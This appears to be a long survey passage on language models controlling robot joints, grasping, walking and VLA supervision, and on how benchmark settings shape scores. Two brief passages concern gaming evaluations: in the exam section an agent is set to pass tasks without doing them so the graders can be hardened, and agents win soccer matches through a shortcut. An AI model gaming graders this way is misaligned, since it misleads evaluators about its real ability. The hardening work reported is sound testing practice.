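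HomeBody's library also limits its flexibility. Astra can use the five skills in any order, but 雷峰网 points out that it can't produce a steady wiping motion if nobody has written one. In URAI, the programming agent can write a missing tool between episodes. Agent as Policy writes what it needs during the task, but it has to reason through much of the task again, which took two thirds of the time in the assembly run.

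## Handling balance, contact and joint-level control

In HomeBody, GPT-6 Astra chooses where a humanoid walks and what it picks up, and a separate controller calculates how far to bend each knee. Some robots have no such controller, and even a good one can fail when the gripper meets a tight socket or a piece of cloth. In these cases, the language model or a program it writes has to control the joints and contact forces.

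### Why this layer is hard

A robot's joints affect one another. If a humanoid stretches out an arm, its weight shifts forward, and the hips and ankles have to compensate at the same moment. In September 2026 the robotics company Galbot had GPT-6 Astra compose a walking motion for a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid, in tests described in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*. Each answer covered half a second of motion in 25 snapshots of 65 numbers, which gave the position and speed of 29 joints and the body's height, tilt and velocity. Each of the 1,625 numbers could be within its limits and the motion could still make the robot fall.

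Contact also changes what a command does. A torque at the knee lifts the body while the foot is on the floor, but only swings the leg when the foot is in the air. Fingers that turn an object have to let go and regrip while other fingers support it. In the Galbot report, Astra controlled a simulated hand that already held a block and had to keep turning it. Astra never dropped the block in five runs, but turned it so slowly that the block was close to its moving target only 4.4% of the time. A policy trained only for this task kept the block close to the target 63.5% of the time, but unlike Astra, it could react at every control step.

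Ordinary cameras don't show force. A low-level controller pulls the gripper towards its target like a spring, so a target inside a solid object becomes pressure:

pressing force = stiffness × distance between the surface and the target behind it

Suppose the stiffness is 2,000 newtons per metre and the model places the target 1.3 centimetres below the table top, the error that ten wrong pixels caused in the URAI example. The gripper presses with 26 newtons, roughly the weight of 2.7 kilograms, but in a picture it looks much like a gripper resting on the table. *RoboUniverse-10K* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured such errors in simulation in November. One task was to press a remote-control button that travels 3.5 millimetres. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol pushed it past its stop with 70 to 138 newtons, and GPT-6.2 Astra never touched it.

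A fixed arm that misses a block can usually wait and try again, but a two-legged robot that stops correcting its balance falls and may break something. If a language model chooses each movement, it detects the tipping far too late to respond. A program can respond within milliseconds, but it only works if the model got the physics right when writing it.

### Four interfaces and a paused simulator

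In July 2026, Berman and colleagues at Anthropic compared several ways of connecting the same models to the same robots. They tested twelve models, including six versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, usually with 35 trials per model and setting. They wrote one prompt per interface and did not tune it for individual models.

| Interface | What the model produces | What acts between the model's replies |
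|---|---|---|
| Direct control | The next torque, force or small movement | Nothing |
| Program control | A Python function that turns sensor readings into actions | The function |
| Policy control | Speed commands, or corrections to proposed movements | A pretrained network |
| Reinforcement learning | A reward, a network design and a training schedule | The network it has trained |

In the direct-control and program tests with simple machines and legged robots, the simulator paused during each reply, so the models did not have to send the 83 commands per second that real balancing requires. The direct-control scores for these robots therefore show how the models might perform if they could answer instantly. The arm tests ran without pauses.

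### Balancing a pendulum and keeping a ball in the air

The simplest tests were a pendulum that the model had to balance upright, a one-legged hopper with a target speed, and TwinFlipper, a game based on pinball. In TwinFlipper, the model controls the flippers and earns points for the time the ball spends above a certain height without touching anything. Hitting the ball as hard as possible earns some points, but a series of controlled bounces earns many more. The group invented the game because solutions to the other two tasks may have been in the models' training data.

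Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 did better than Opus 4 and 4.1 on almost all of these tests. The gains were largest when the models wrote Python or trained a policy. Under direct control, every model played TwinFlipper badly, and the hopper results were the noisiest.

On the pendulum and in TwinFlipper, average first attempts were similar across models, with the older Opus 4 and 4.1 very slightly ahead. Claude Mythos Preview was an exception on the pendulum, where many of its first attempts already worked. The newer models improved much more between attempts because they changed their approach after a failure.

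The best attempt matters most to an engineer who can rehearse in simulation and freeze the resulting program, but the first attempt matters more to someone connecting a model to a real legged robot, because a person has to pick the robot up after every failure. With a larger reasoning budget, the newer models did worse on these tasks, possibly because they made simple controllers too elaborate.

### Robots with legs

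Attempts to have a language model output joint-level commands for a walking robot go back to the 2023 paper *Prompt a Robot to Walk*. Berman and colleagues tried this with two simulated Unitree robots, the four-legged Go2 with 12 joints and the G1 humanoid with 29. In one test the robot had to stand up from a collapsed position, and in another it had to start standing and stay upright.

Program control worked best on the Go2 robot. Controllers written by Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview set the motor torques and kept the robot balanced for nearly two seconds, which the researchers consider long enough to demonstrate stable balance. Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.4 wrote similarly good controllers but lagged far behind when they chose the torques themselves. Under direct control, Opus 4.6 could keep the robot balanced but never got it to its feet in trials that started with it on its back.

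The humanoid was harder still. No model raised it from a collapsed pose in any trial, but the newer Claude models kept it upright for longer when it started on its feet. In one recording, a Python controller written by Opus 4.6 holds the humanoid up, though its torso starts to twist, whereas the same robot collapses without commands.

GPT-6 Astra had more help in Galbot's September test but still couldn't walk reliably. A trained network followed the motions Astra composed, and the software supplied a route through an obstacle course. PASSAGE, a system with a trained motion generator, reached the goal on the same course in 13 seconds. On Astra's first attempt, the robot advanced about 1.6 metres and fell. On the next three, it stayed upright but hardly moved. For the fifth, Astra had summaries of its failures and a recorded walking clip from another course. The robot stayed up for the full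 30 seconds and got 2.6 metres closer to the goal, but was still 6.5 metres away.

That last run took 250 calls averaging 40 seconds each, or about 2.8 hours of computing for half a minute of motion. PASSAGE plans in about 0.08 seconds per call. A language model that answered 500 times faster would about match that speed, but it would still have to learn to compose a coherent gait.

### Reaching and grasping: from 5.5% to most tasks

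Berman and colleagues tested arm control on 40 simulated kitchen tasks from LIBERO, such as putting a plate on the stove. Under direct control, the model sent a small gripper movement and received new images and force readings, but never the objects' positions. Success rates ranged from 0 to 5.5%, with Mythos Preview scoring highest at 11 of 200 episodes.

The newer models got further before failing. Opus 4.6 was much more likely than Opus 4 or 4.1 to reach the right object, touch it and grasp it. Mythos Preview touched and grasped objects less often than Opus 4.6 but completed more tasks, because it made fewer mistakes.

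One tool let the model move a small red X to any point on the gripper's camera image and find out what object was there and how far away it was. On ten of the tasks, this raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32% (from 3 to 16 of 50 episodes). Depth maps and coloured outlines of the objects had little effect, although they contained similar information. A single distance for a point the model has chosen is apparently easier to use than a whole depth map.

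Later models have surpassed the earlier figures for reaching and grasping. In Galbot's September tests, Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts at ten simulated tasks, mostly picking up and placing objects with one arm. It chose the gripper poses itself, without demonstrations. On real arms, Leet and colleagues found that performance doubled every 53.9 days between July and October 2026, but that the models were still not precise or efficient enough to finish the tasks within a practical number of actions.

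Liu and colleagues made the test harder again in November. Coding agents controlled one or two simulated arms through joint commands, using only camera images and the state of the joints. The agents had one attempt at each of 500 new tasks, without demonstrations, and the simulation advanced only when they sent a command.

| Model | One arm (200 tasks) | Two arms (300 tasks) | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
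| GPT-6.2 Astra | 84.5% | 86.7% | 85.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.5% | 78.3% | 76.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 52.0% | 56.3% | 54.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44.5% | 52.7% | 49.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 17.0% | 5.3% | 10.0% |

The tasks differ from Anthropic's, so the change from 5.5% to 85.8% doesn't give an exact rate of progress. But joint commands clearly no longer prevent the strongest models from picking things up. Grasping separates them from the weaker models. The seven models that scored 10% or less still succeeded in 32% of tasks that only required toppling or pressing something, compared with 0 to 4% in categories that required a grasp.

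Much of the skill lies in writing the missing layer of software first. Liu and colleagues saw this when they trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on about 17,000 runs by GPT-6 Astra. Its success rate rose from 0.8% to 21.2%. They then examined 22 runs on one-arm tasks that it could newly solve. In every run, it had used the robot's published dimensions to write a function for the gripper's position at any set of joint angles, and worked out the matching Jacobian. This is a table of how far the gripper moves when each joint turns slightly:

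small gripper movement ≈ Jacobian × small changes in the joint angles

Solving this equation for the joint angles lets the model choose where the gripper should go and calculate the angles from that position. Before training, Qwen wrote a function to do this in only 3 of 21 runs and mostly guessed the joint angles in the others. After training, it moved the gripper 3 to 12 centimetres at a time and used new images to correct its course. Training helped little with two arms, where success rose from zero to 8.3%, because the model still misjudged distances in the images.

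### What remains difficult after contact

In the same tests, about 80% of the four strongest models' failures came after the robot had touched the object. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, put a lid on 6 millimetres off centre and tilted by 5.6 degrees, when the tolerances were 2 millimetres and 4 degrees. In the camera image, this lid looks almost identical to one that Opus 5.5 placed correctly.

Language models have hardly improved at handling cloth. The four strongest models succeeded in 28% to 41% of cloth tasks. The two better models beat GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol by 3 percentage points on cloth, compared with 35 to 38 points on assembly, tool use and pick-and-place. All four failed to fold a towel in half; GPT-6.2 Astra folded it diagonally and Opus 5.5 crumpled it. In September, RoboDawn, a system described in *Transferring the Intelligence of VLMs to Robotic Control* (2026), put a block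 in a basket in 9 of 10 trials on real robots but folded cloth in none of 10. Astra folded a shirt in 8 of 10 real trials with URAI, so the task is possible, but a person had first guided another agent in writing a tool for it.

Insertion fails mostly in the last few millimetres. *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-6 Astra both to state the intended result of each movement and to judge whether the movement had achieved it. The analysis covered 12 benchmarks, including logs that other groups had released. In half of the successful episodes, the robot recovered from at least one failed movement. Astra recovered from 57.7% of failed movements overall but from only about a third of misalignments, and having more attempts left did not help. Misalignment was the main failure in tight insertion tasks where Astra had only camera images.

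Astra's judgements are imperfect labels. They initially matched human annotators on 79% of 400 movements, and on more than 90% after the annotators rechecked the disagreements. The pattern still fits the 11 failed plug insertions in the SenseTime report and the much higher success rates on tasks where Astra received touch readings, although it also had expert guidance on those tasks. Another picture adds little if the outcome depends on a contact force.

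Du and colleagues also show that many grasping errors are small. Three in five failed grasps went wrong as the fingers closed, usually because they pinched an edge of the object or closed just beside or above it. In almost one in ten, the gripper was already empty when Astra told it to lift or carry the object. Checking the gap between the fingers, as the block-and-bowl program does, would catch many of these cases.

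When pouring, the model also has to judge the amount by eye. In the RoboDawn tests, the model stopped pouring before the cup had enough liquid. If it pours too much, it can't easily put the liquid back.

### Starting from a robot that can already walk

Many robot makers and research groups offer trained walking policies that take speed commands. The policy adjusts the legs many times a second, and the language model only has to set the forward, sideways and turning speeds. The language model therefore doesn't have to keep the robot balanced, at least on ground the policy can handle.

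Berman and colleagues tested this arrangement with the simulated Go2 on eleven tasks, including walking to a table marked with a blue X, finding the way through a maze and returning to the start from memory. The models got a picture from the robot's camera at intervals. Mythos Preview scored highest, at 54 out of 100, and Opus 4.6 scored 38 to 40 at most reasoning settings. The remaining errors came mainly from the models losing track of where the robot was. The most useful aid was a line of text giving the robot's compass heading in degrees, which raised every model's score. Drawing a depth map over the camera image made the stronger models slightly worse.

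The models also had difficulty planning a whole walk in advance. In one task, they received a map of an L-shaped corridor and had to write all the speed commands without camera images. Mythos Preview did well after one practice run. On a longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 succeeded, even with twenty practice runs.

On a real Go2, no model managed to walk a loop around the office corridors. Some walked past the opening where they should have turned, and others turned too far and went back the way they had come. In one run, Opus 4.6 had a crosshair drawn on its camera image and treated a small bin to the left of the crosshair as out of the way. The bin was directly in front of the robot, which caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres. In another run, Grok 4.1 Fast steered the robot towards a glass door because the glass reflected a table, and someone had to stop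 the robot. In both runs the error was in the model's commands, which the walking policy carried out.

Later models navigate better. In Galbot's tests, Astra followed written directions through simulated buildings in 46 of 50 episodes from one set and 39 of 50 from another, using a single forward camera and no map. The simulator moved the viewpoint in 25-centimetre steps, so these episodes did not test leg control. Astra was less efficient when it had to search for an object. It succeeded in 41 of 50 episodes in one set of buildings, but its score fell to 44% after accounting for the length of its detours.

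Whole-body controllers handle balance and joint movements for humanoids, as walking policies do for robot dogs. Galbot connected Astra to pretrained whole-body controllers and tested it on 30 simulated tasks from HumanoidBench. Astra chose walking speeds or target positions for the pelvis and wrists, and received exact information about the scene from the simulator. It scored higher than the best of three published learning methods on 13 tasks and reached the benchmark's success threshold on six, including walking, crawling and a maze. It could not get the robot through a door, and on the stairs the robot fell in one run and retreated in the other.

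A ready-made controller also has to be calibrated. When a script set one to 1.25 metres per second, the humanoid walked at about 1.48. After ten seconds at that speed, it would be more than two metres past the planned point, so a model or program that doesn't check the robot's position will soon be using an inaccurate estimate of it.

### Letting a VLA make the movements

A VLA can play the same role for contact that a walking policy plays for balance. It proposes the next movements, and the language model accepts, edits or replaces them. Berman and colleagues tried this on the 40 LIBERO tasks with the VLA MolmoAct. Success rates were far higher than under direct control, but every combination did worse than MolmoAct alone.

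The main reason was that the models overruled good proposals. Mythos Preview was better than Opus 4.5 and 4.6 at controlling the arm alone, but it did worse in this role because it replaced MolmoAct's movements too often. Deferring to MolmoAct would have succeeded in many of those cases.

Always deferring to the VLA also fails when the VLA can't do the task. Berman and colleagues added three tasks that MolmoAct could not do at all. Opus 4 and 4.1 accepted its proposals about as often as they had on the familiar tasks. Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 deferred much less, apparently because they noticed that the VLA was failing, but they usually couldn't correct it. Only Mythos Preview solved a substantial share of these tasks. Supervision therefore helped somewhat on these tasks, although it hurt on tasks the VLA could already do.

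By September, Galbot had run Astra and π0.5, separately and together, on 15 simulated household tasks from RoboCasa, using the same 75 starting scenes for each method.

| Tasks | π0.5 alone | Astra alone | Astra supervising π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step, in π0.5's training | 13 of 25 | 7 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Multi-step, in π0.5's training | 3 of 25 | 4 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
| Multi-step, new to π0.5 | 1 of 25 | 14 of 25 | 9 of 25 |
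| All | 17 of 75 | 25 of 75 | 29 of 75 |

Astra supervising the VLA did best overall, but its small lead over Astra alone could be due to chance. On tasks the VLA had never trained for, Astra did worse supervising it than working alone, presumably because it used up its decisions correcting poor proposals. The VLA also did better alone on some tasks. It placed a mug under a coffee machine in three of five episodes, while Astra failed in all five, both with and without the VLA.

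The VLA helped most on the tasks that were hardest to coordinate. On ten tasks with simulated multi-fingered hands, Astra alone scored 17 out of 100, the VLA alone scored 44, and the two together scored 62. Astra supplied 12% of the movements in the combined runs, mostly to recover from missed grasps and failed placements. Supplying fewer movements doesn't reduce Astra's model calls to the same extent, because it still reviews the proposals it accepts. On the RoboCasa tasks, the combination needed a median of 108 requests per episode, compared with 85 for Astra alone.

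Interventions have a second cost, which Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation*, set out in November. A VLA trained on whole tasks has mostly seen the arm in positions that occur when a task goes well. If the language model moves the arm somewhere else and then hands back control, the VLA may never have seen anything similar. They define a safe region for handing over:

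handover region = all situations in which the policy completes the command with probability of at least 1 − ε

Here ε is the failure rate the user accepts. Better prompts can help the language model stay inside this region, but the region itself depends mainly on the VLA's training data. Fang and colleagues therefore retrained π0.5 on short pieces of tasks in which the robot touches an object, starting from many positions around it. The agent, Claude Opus 5.5, then follows the same procedure for every contact:

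1. It finds the object with its vision tools.
2. A motion planner moves the gripper to a point 8 to 12 centimetres above the grasp point, which is inside the region.
3. The VLA receives a short command, such as "Pick up the stapler with the left arm", and runs briefly.
4. The agent checks new images. If the grasp has failed, it moves the gripper back into the region before trying again.

On the 50 tasks of the RoboTwin 2.0 simulator, with randomly altered scenes, this system succeeded in 98.4% of 500 episodes. A similar system with an ordinary whole-task VLA succeeded in 72.0%, and π0.5 without an agent succeeded in 40.0%. In unaltered scenes the two combined systems both succeeded in about 96%, so the gain comes from handling altered scenes better. The method needs robot data for training, and the simulator's scripted expert supplied it for 147 kinds of contact.

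A second round of training cut model fees by 41.3% and time by 37.5% per episode without lowering success, because the agent could hand over to the VLA earlier. For this round, the group took its successful runs, cut out the hesitations and retries, had the agent perform the tasks again without them, and added these recordings to the VLA's training data. *ESI* (2026) similarly trains the VLA on its own productive movements and the language model's effective corrections, leaving out the failed ones.

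### Having the model train a policy

A language model can also stay out of the control loop and instead help train a small, fast policy that moves the robot. Training the policy with reinforcement learning requires a reward function that scores its behavior, and writing one is difficult. In 2023 several papers, including *Language to Rewards* and *Eureka*, used language models to write reward functions. In *Eureka*, the model proposed a reward, software trained a policy with it in simulation, and the model then revised the reward using the training statistics.

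The models in Anthropic's July study also had to design the network, choose the training schedule and deploy the result, all within 1.5 hours for the simple machines and 4 hours for the legged robots. Nearly all of them did worse this way than when they wrote a Python controller. In TwinFlipper, only GPT-5.4 consistently trained a competent policy, and on the pendulum and the hopper it came close behind Mythos Preview. These two models also trained the best policies for the legged robots. One plausible reason for the difficulty is that a single bad choice can ruin a training run, and it takes a long time to find out.

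*MimicAgent* (2026) avoids much of the reward problem by having language-model agents write an example of the movement instead. One agent diagnoses failed tests of the generated motion program, and another revises the code. Reinforcement learning then trains a robot dog's policy to imitate the motion, with reward terms of the form

reward = e^(−k × error)

Each term equals 1 when the robot matches the example exactly and shrinks towards 0 as the robot deviates from it. The constant k sets how strict the score is. The example can be crude because training in simulation with varied physics makes it workable on a real robot.

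The most complete version so far runs on real hardware. Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ENPIRE*, gave coding agents eight identical two-armed robot stations in June 2026. The agents were Codex with GPT-5.5, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Kimi Code with Kimi K2.6. The work had two stages. First, the agents used feedback from people to build the test environment:

- safety limits on where and how the robot may move;
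- a program that puts the objects back after each attempt;
- a program that decides whether an attempt succeeded.

The success check for pin insertion combines the camera image with the gripper's height and an estimate of the contact force, which make up for some of what the camera misses. Once the environment was fixed, the agents worked without people, reading papers, changing the training code, running experiments on the robots and sharing the results.

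Code without trained networks was not enough for the contact-heavy work. In the Push-T task, the robot has to push a T-shaped block into a marked position. All three agents solved it in simulation by writing and tuning control programs, the faster two in about two hours. On the real robot, two of the three failed because friction and the block's movements varied between attempts. Xiao and colleagues then let the agents train networks as well, using imitation, reinforcement learning or a mixture of both.

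The agents developed policies with a 99% success rate at pushing the block, putting pins into 4-millimetre holes and cutting a zip tie, with up to eight retries allowed per run. If the tries were independent, a policy that succeeded 44% of the time on a single try would reach 99% within eight. They aren't independent, because the policy can see its last failure and adjust, and this ability to recover is useful in itself. But the success rate on the first try could be lower than 99%, which matters to a factory that needs a pin to go in on the first push.

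With eight robots, the agents perfected pin insertion in about 40 minutes, compared with more than an hour and a half with one, but they used disproportionately more tokens. Their notes on what they had learned helped them train a policy that seats a graphics card in its socket. In a simulated kitchen, an agent found by itself that a VLA grasps better if a planner first moves the gripper above the object, much as in Fang and colleagues' procedure.

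A policy trained this way runs at 30 Hz on a single graphics card, on top of a joint controller that runs at 100 Hz. The gripper closes with limited force instead of to a fixed width, so a misaligned pin causes a stall rather than a broken part. The language model's delay affects only how long training takes. Xiao and colleagues still had to supply human feedback for each task, and they did not test any robot that can fall over.

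## Testing a controller under realistic conditions

Xiao and colleagues reached a 99% success rate with up to eight retries allowed per run, and rules like this affect every success rate. A score can change a great deal depending on whether the simulated world pauses while the model generates a response, whether anyone may reset the scene, and whether the model is given exact object positions. It also depends on the step and time limits, the harness and the number of attempts.

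### One exam with three settings

*Embodied First Exam*, published in November 2026, changes several of these rules while keeping the tasks the same. It contains 1,156 simulated tasks for 47 robots, including arms, humanoids, robot dogs, dexterous hands and drones. It adapts 745 tasks from existing benchmarks and adds 411 new ones, such as untying knots, turning the pages of a book and playing badminton. A coding agent gets the instruction and an interface to the robot, and chooses how to control it.

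A task can run in up to three settings, always with the same starting scene, success rule and time limit.

| | Standard | Realtime | Privileged |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent gets | Camera images, depth, joint readings | The same | The exact state of every object |
| Resets | None, or 3 to 50 in some groups of tasks | The same | Unlimited |
| While the model thinks | The world waits | The world keeps running | The agent experiments in its own copy of the simulator |
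| What the grader checks | The live episode | The live episode | Usually a recorded motion, replayed in a fresh simulator |

The tasks have time limits of 30 minutes to four hours. The grading program runs where the agent cannot access it. Before adding a group of tasks, the researchers told an agent to try to pass them without doing them, and fixed the grader if the agent succeeded.

Eight agents then took a core set of 456 hard tasks, without demonstrations and with one attempt per test.

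| Model and harness | Standard (456 tests) | Privileged (391) | Realtime (54) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 33.6% | 77.5% | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code | 25.0% | 59.3% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, Antigravity CLI | 24.1% | 42.7% | 9.3% |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro, Claude Code | 10.1% | 37.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Antigravity CLI | 6.4% | 23.8% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3.8 Max, Claude Code | 3.7% | 9.5% | 1.9% |
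| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, DeepSeek Harness | 3.1% | 16.9% | 1.9% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash, Claude Code | 2.4% | 9.7% | 0.0% |

Astra solved 34% of the tasks with sensors alone, but the tasks were hard. The researchers had removed tasks they judged easy and tasks that GPT-6 Luna, a weaker model from the same family, had solved, which may put Astra in particular at a disadvantage. However, the 34% includes successes after permitted resets, and Astra solved 26% in the first episode alone.

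The researchers also split 427 of the tasks into stages, such as opening a fridge and putting a tomato in it, and had a coding agent label where each failed attempt went wrong. When they reached a stage that required contact, the five weaker agents failed without making that contact 9% to 19% of the time, compared with 3% to 4% for the three strongest. Different agents often failed at the same stage. In one task, a wheeled two-armed robot has to throw away three batteries from two rooms. Astra, Opus 5.5 and Argon each put the first battery in the bin and then tipped the robot over on the way to the second.

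### When the world doesn't wait

The exam has 54 core tasks, all with moving objects or other time pressure, and each is run both with the clock paused and with it running. GPT-6 Astra solved 23 with the clock paused and 17 with it running, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 10 and 4, and Gemini 4 Argon solved 15 and 5. Astra's drop of six tasks could partly be chance, but all three models did worse with the clock running, and their combined total fell from 48 to 26. The running clock was also lenient on tasks where the physics takes a lot of computing, because the simulation runs at a fixed fraction of real time. At half speed, the model gets twice as long to think.

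Anthropic paused the simulator in its July 2026 tests because it expects models to get faster. But results from a paused simulator are a poor guide to what a current model will do on a machine that keeps moving, and the difference may not appear in the success rate. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a test called RT-Safe, in which agents completed 91.3% of tasks with the world paused and 94.1% with it running. With the world running, though, collisions were 12.3 times as frequent, and the share of runs that finished without a safety incident fell from 19.8% to 0.7%.

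A simulated test can account for a model's thinking time in several ways. The simplest is to keep the simulator running while the model thinks, as the exam does. Zhao and colleagues instead save the state of the world when the robot takes its picture and freeze the physics while the model answers. They then restore the saved state and run it forward by the measured delay, with the robot following the commands it already had. The delay therefore excludes the time a computer needs to draw the images. *Reflex* (2026), which tests trained policies, measures the delay on real equipment and inserts an equivalent delay into the simulation, adjusting for the simulator's speed. A simulator that runs at half speed, for example, needs two seconds to play out a one-second delay.

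Some tests advance the clock by a fixed amount for each token the model writes. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* notes that this is easy to reproduce but doesn't reflect the delay of a deployed system. Measured delays are more realistic but harder to reproduce, because they change with the hardware and the load on the provider's servers. Results from tests where time passes while the model writes should therefore be reported with the delays.

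Du and colleagues time each decision from the end of the last observation request to the start of the next action the robot carries out, including any calls in between that only read information. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* also recommends reporting the time from when the camera takes a picture to when the action based on it takes effect. This includes perception, communication and queuing delays as well as the model's own. It notes that test reports rarely state what the robot does during this delay. The robot might hold its pose, continue its last command or retreat to a safe position, and these lead to very different outcomes on a moving robot.

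*The World Won't Wait* (2026) finds the same problem in tests that use video games, where Mario may keep running towards an enemy while the model decides whether to jump. It proposes running the same agent on the same tasks under different clocks.

### What resets and exact positions are worth

GPT-6 Astra solved 77% of the exam's Privileged tests but 30% of the Standard tests for the same 391 tasks. To find out why, the researchers added parts of the Privileged tests' extra help to the Standard interface. Fifty of the tasks in these follow-up tests ran with the clock running, so the baseline was 28% instead of 30%.

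| What Astra got in addition | All 391 tasks | The 50 on a running clock |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28% | 30% |
| Exact state of every object | 45% | 38% |
| Unlimited resets and saved states | 53% | 64% |
| Both | 68% | 80% |
| The full Privileged setting | 77% | 84% |

Saved states let Astra return to the moment before a hard step instead of repeating the whole task. Two thirds of its successes with resets came in an episode that started from a saved state, and only 14% came in the first episode.

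Exact positions helped Astra more with coarse steps than with precise ones, and on precise steps resets helped more than exact positions. Of 91 attempts that had failed at a step needing precision, such as fitting a part, Astra solved 19% in a repeat run without extra help, in which the interface also no longer told it when it had succeeded. Knowing the exact positions raised this to only 21%, while resets raised it to 36%. For 97 failures at coarser steps, such as putting something into a container, exact positions raised the share solved from 14% to 34%. Better vision alone may therefore not fix insertion, because the model must still get the peg into the hole after locating it.

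A real robot has no saved states, so a person has to put everything back to reset it. Testers therefore need to report the first attempt separately from attempts after practice. In a small demonstration in *Embodied First Exam*, Astra and Opus 5.5 each had eight trials in a row at steering a real arm that held a metal loop around a bent wire. A trial ended when the loop touched the wire. Astra covered 60% of the wire in its first trial and all of it in its last two. Opus 5.5 covered nothing in its first trial and between 40% and 80% in the others. With one series per agent, luck may explain part of the improvement, but Astra's result could truthfully be reported as either 60% or 100%. AA-Robotics-Sim handles this by allowing five practice episodes and then scoring only new scenes.

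### The harness is part of the score

On the 456 Standard tests, GPT-6 Astra solved 34% in Codex and 22% in Claude Code, with the same tasks, time limits and reasoning effort. That gap is larger than the one between Astra and Opus 5.5 in the main table. Opus 5.5 solved 26% in Codex and 25% in Claude Code. Gemini 4 Argon solved 29% in OpenAI's Codex and 24% in Google's own Antigravity CLI.

The comparison is imperfect. Codex and Claude Code each support only their own company's message format, so the researchers put an adapter between them and the other companies' models, which may have lowered Astra's performance. Part of Argon's gap may come from a content filter. When Google's filter blocks a reply, Antigravity CLI ends the session and the attempt usually fails, whereas Codex sends the request again.

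A company that wants to buy a model for its robots may learn little from a score that measures a model and its harness together. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) criticizes many benchmarks for not stating whether they test the model alone or the whole system. This omission matters when someone concludes that one model is better at robotics than another, but it matters little to the owner of a single robot, who needs to know whether the whole system works.

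The set-up also includes limits on time, model calls and simulation steps. *OpenRUA* (2026), which tested Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code with a paused simulator, allowed 500 turns and four hours of working time per episode, with no limit on simulation steps. Zhang and colleagues allowed 100 model calls by default and kept the benchmark's step limit. In one of their side tests, Astra could see only through one wrist camera and failed to pick up an object, but it succeeded with 170 calls and a limit of 400 steps.

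### What agents choose and what works

A coding agent also read the logs of 1,489 randomly chosen attempts from the exam and labelled how each had controlled the robot. In the Standard setting, where the clock is paused, 61% of the attempts used direct control. In the Realtime setting, 97% used a program, and in 82% of the attempts a program ran the whole control loop. In the Privileged setting, where an agent can test a program as often as it likes, the agent wrote one in 82% of the attempts.

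GPT-6 Astra used each method to drop three bottles into a dustbin. In the Privileged setting it wrote a script and finished in five minutes. In the Standard setting it sent one command at a time and looked at the images after each. It knocked over a bottle, picked it up and finished about 30 seconds before the time limit. In a badminton match on a running clock, Astra wrote a program that followed the shuttlecock with two cameras, predicted its flight and swung the racket. It improved the program whenever play paused, and won 11–4.

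These percentages show which methods agents chose, but they can't show which method works better, because agents can choose badly and nobody assigned the methods. The choice varies with the task, the model and the setting, so a success rate for programs would also reflect those differences. For example, if agents write programs mainly for the hardest tasks, programs will look worse than they are. A fair comparison would have the same agent attempt the same scenes once with each method, as Ge and colleagues did with their interfaces.

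In one soccer task, the agent controls two humanoids joint by joint against a trained opponent, so it first needs a way to make them walk. This task comes closer to an experiment because only one of its two versions includes a graphics processor and a reinforcement learning library.

| Standard and Realtime attempts | With graphics processor | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 20 | 20 |
| Trained a policy by reinforcement learning | 17 | 0 |
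| Scored at least one goal | 9 | 3 |
| Won | 4 | 0 |

All four winners used a policy they had trained. With the graphics processor, Astra trained its robots to walk and control the ball, added tactics in ordinary code, and won 10–8. Without it, Astra wrote the walking motion by hand, its robots fell 59 times, and it lost 3–13. This fits the earlier evidence about balance, but the version with the graphics processor also included copies of the match for training and an example of how to train, so it's unclear which of these made the difference. In the Privileged setting, agents won five matches through a shortcut, reusing the opponent's walking network.

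### How much 19 out of 20 proves

GPT-6 Astra put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts in Robocurve's test and in 3 of 3 with URAI. Robocurve's result is stronger evidence, despite its lower success rate, because it comes from more attempts.

The quantity of interest is the true success rate, meaning how often the controller would succeed over a very large number of attempts. If that rate is p, then

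chance of 3 successes in 3 attempts = p³

A controller with a true success rate of 70% would still succeed in three trials out of three 34% of the time. At a true rate of 29%, the chance falls to about 2.5%, the common cut-off for each end of a 95% confidence interval. Three successes in three trials therefore fit any true rate from 29% to 100%.

For Robocurve's result, the calculation has to cover 19 or more successes:

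chance of at least 19 in 20 = p²⁰ + 20 × p¹⁹ × (1 − p)

If a controller succeeds in 19 of 20 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 75% to 99.9%. A controller with a true rate of 75% would succeed at least 19 times in 20 attempts about 2.4% of the time, and one with a true rate of 99.9% would fail at least once about 2% of the time.

| Observed | True rates that fit (95% range) |
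|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 29% to 100% |
| 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% |
| 19 of 20 | 75% to 99.9% |
| 95 of 100 | 89% to 98% |

Even if every attempt succeeds, it takes 72 attempts for the lower end of the range to reach 95%. The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. If an operator puts the block in nearly the same place each time, twenty successes are little evidence that the controller works elsewhere on the table. URAI's three trials were not independent, because the last two reused a script from the first.

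Repeated attempts at the same task can differ a lot. Du and colleagues list three runs of a simulated task in which a robot hand waters a plant. One ran out of time after 10,150 control steps, one ended after 575 steps because the hand pulled the trigger away from the plant, and one succeeded after 12,536 steps. Only the successful run included feedback, so it isn't a direct repeat of the others, but the two runs without feedback failed in very different ways.

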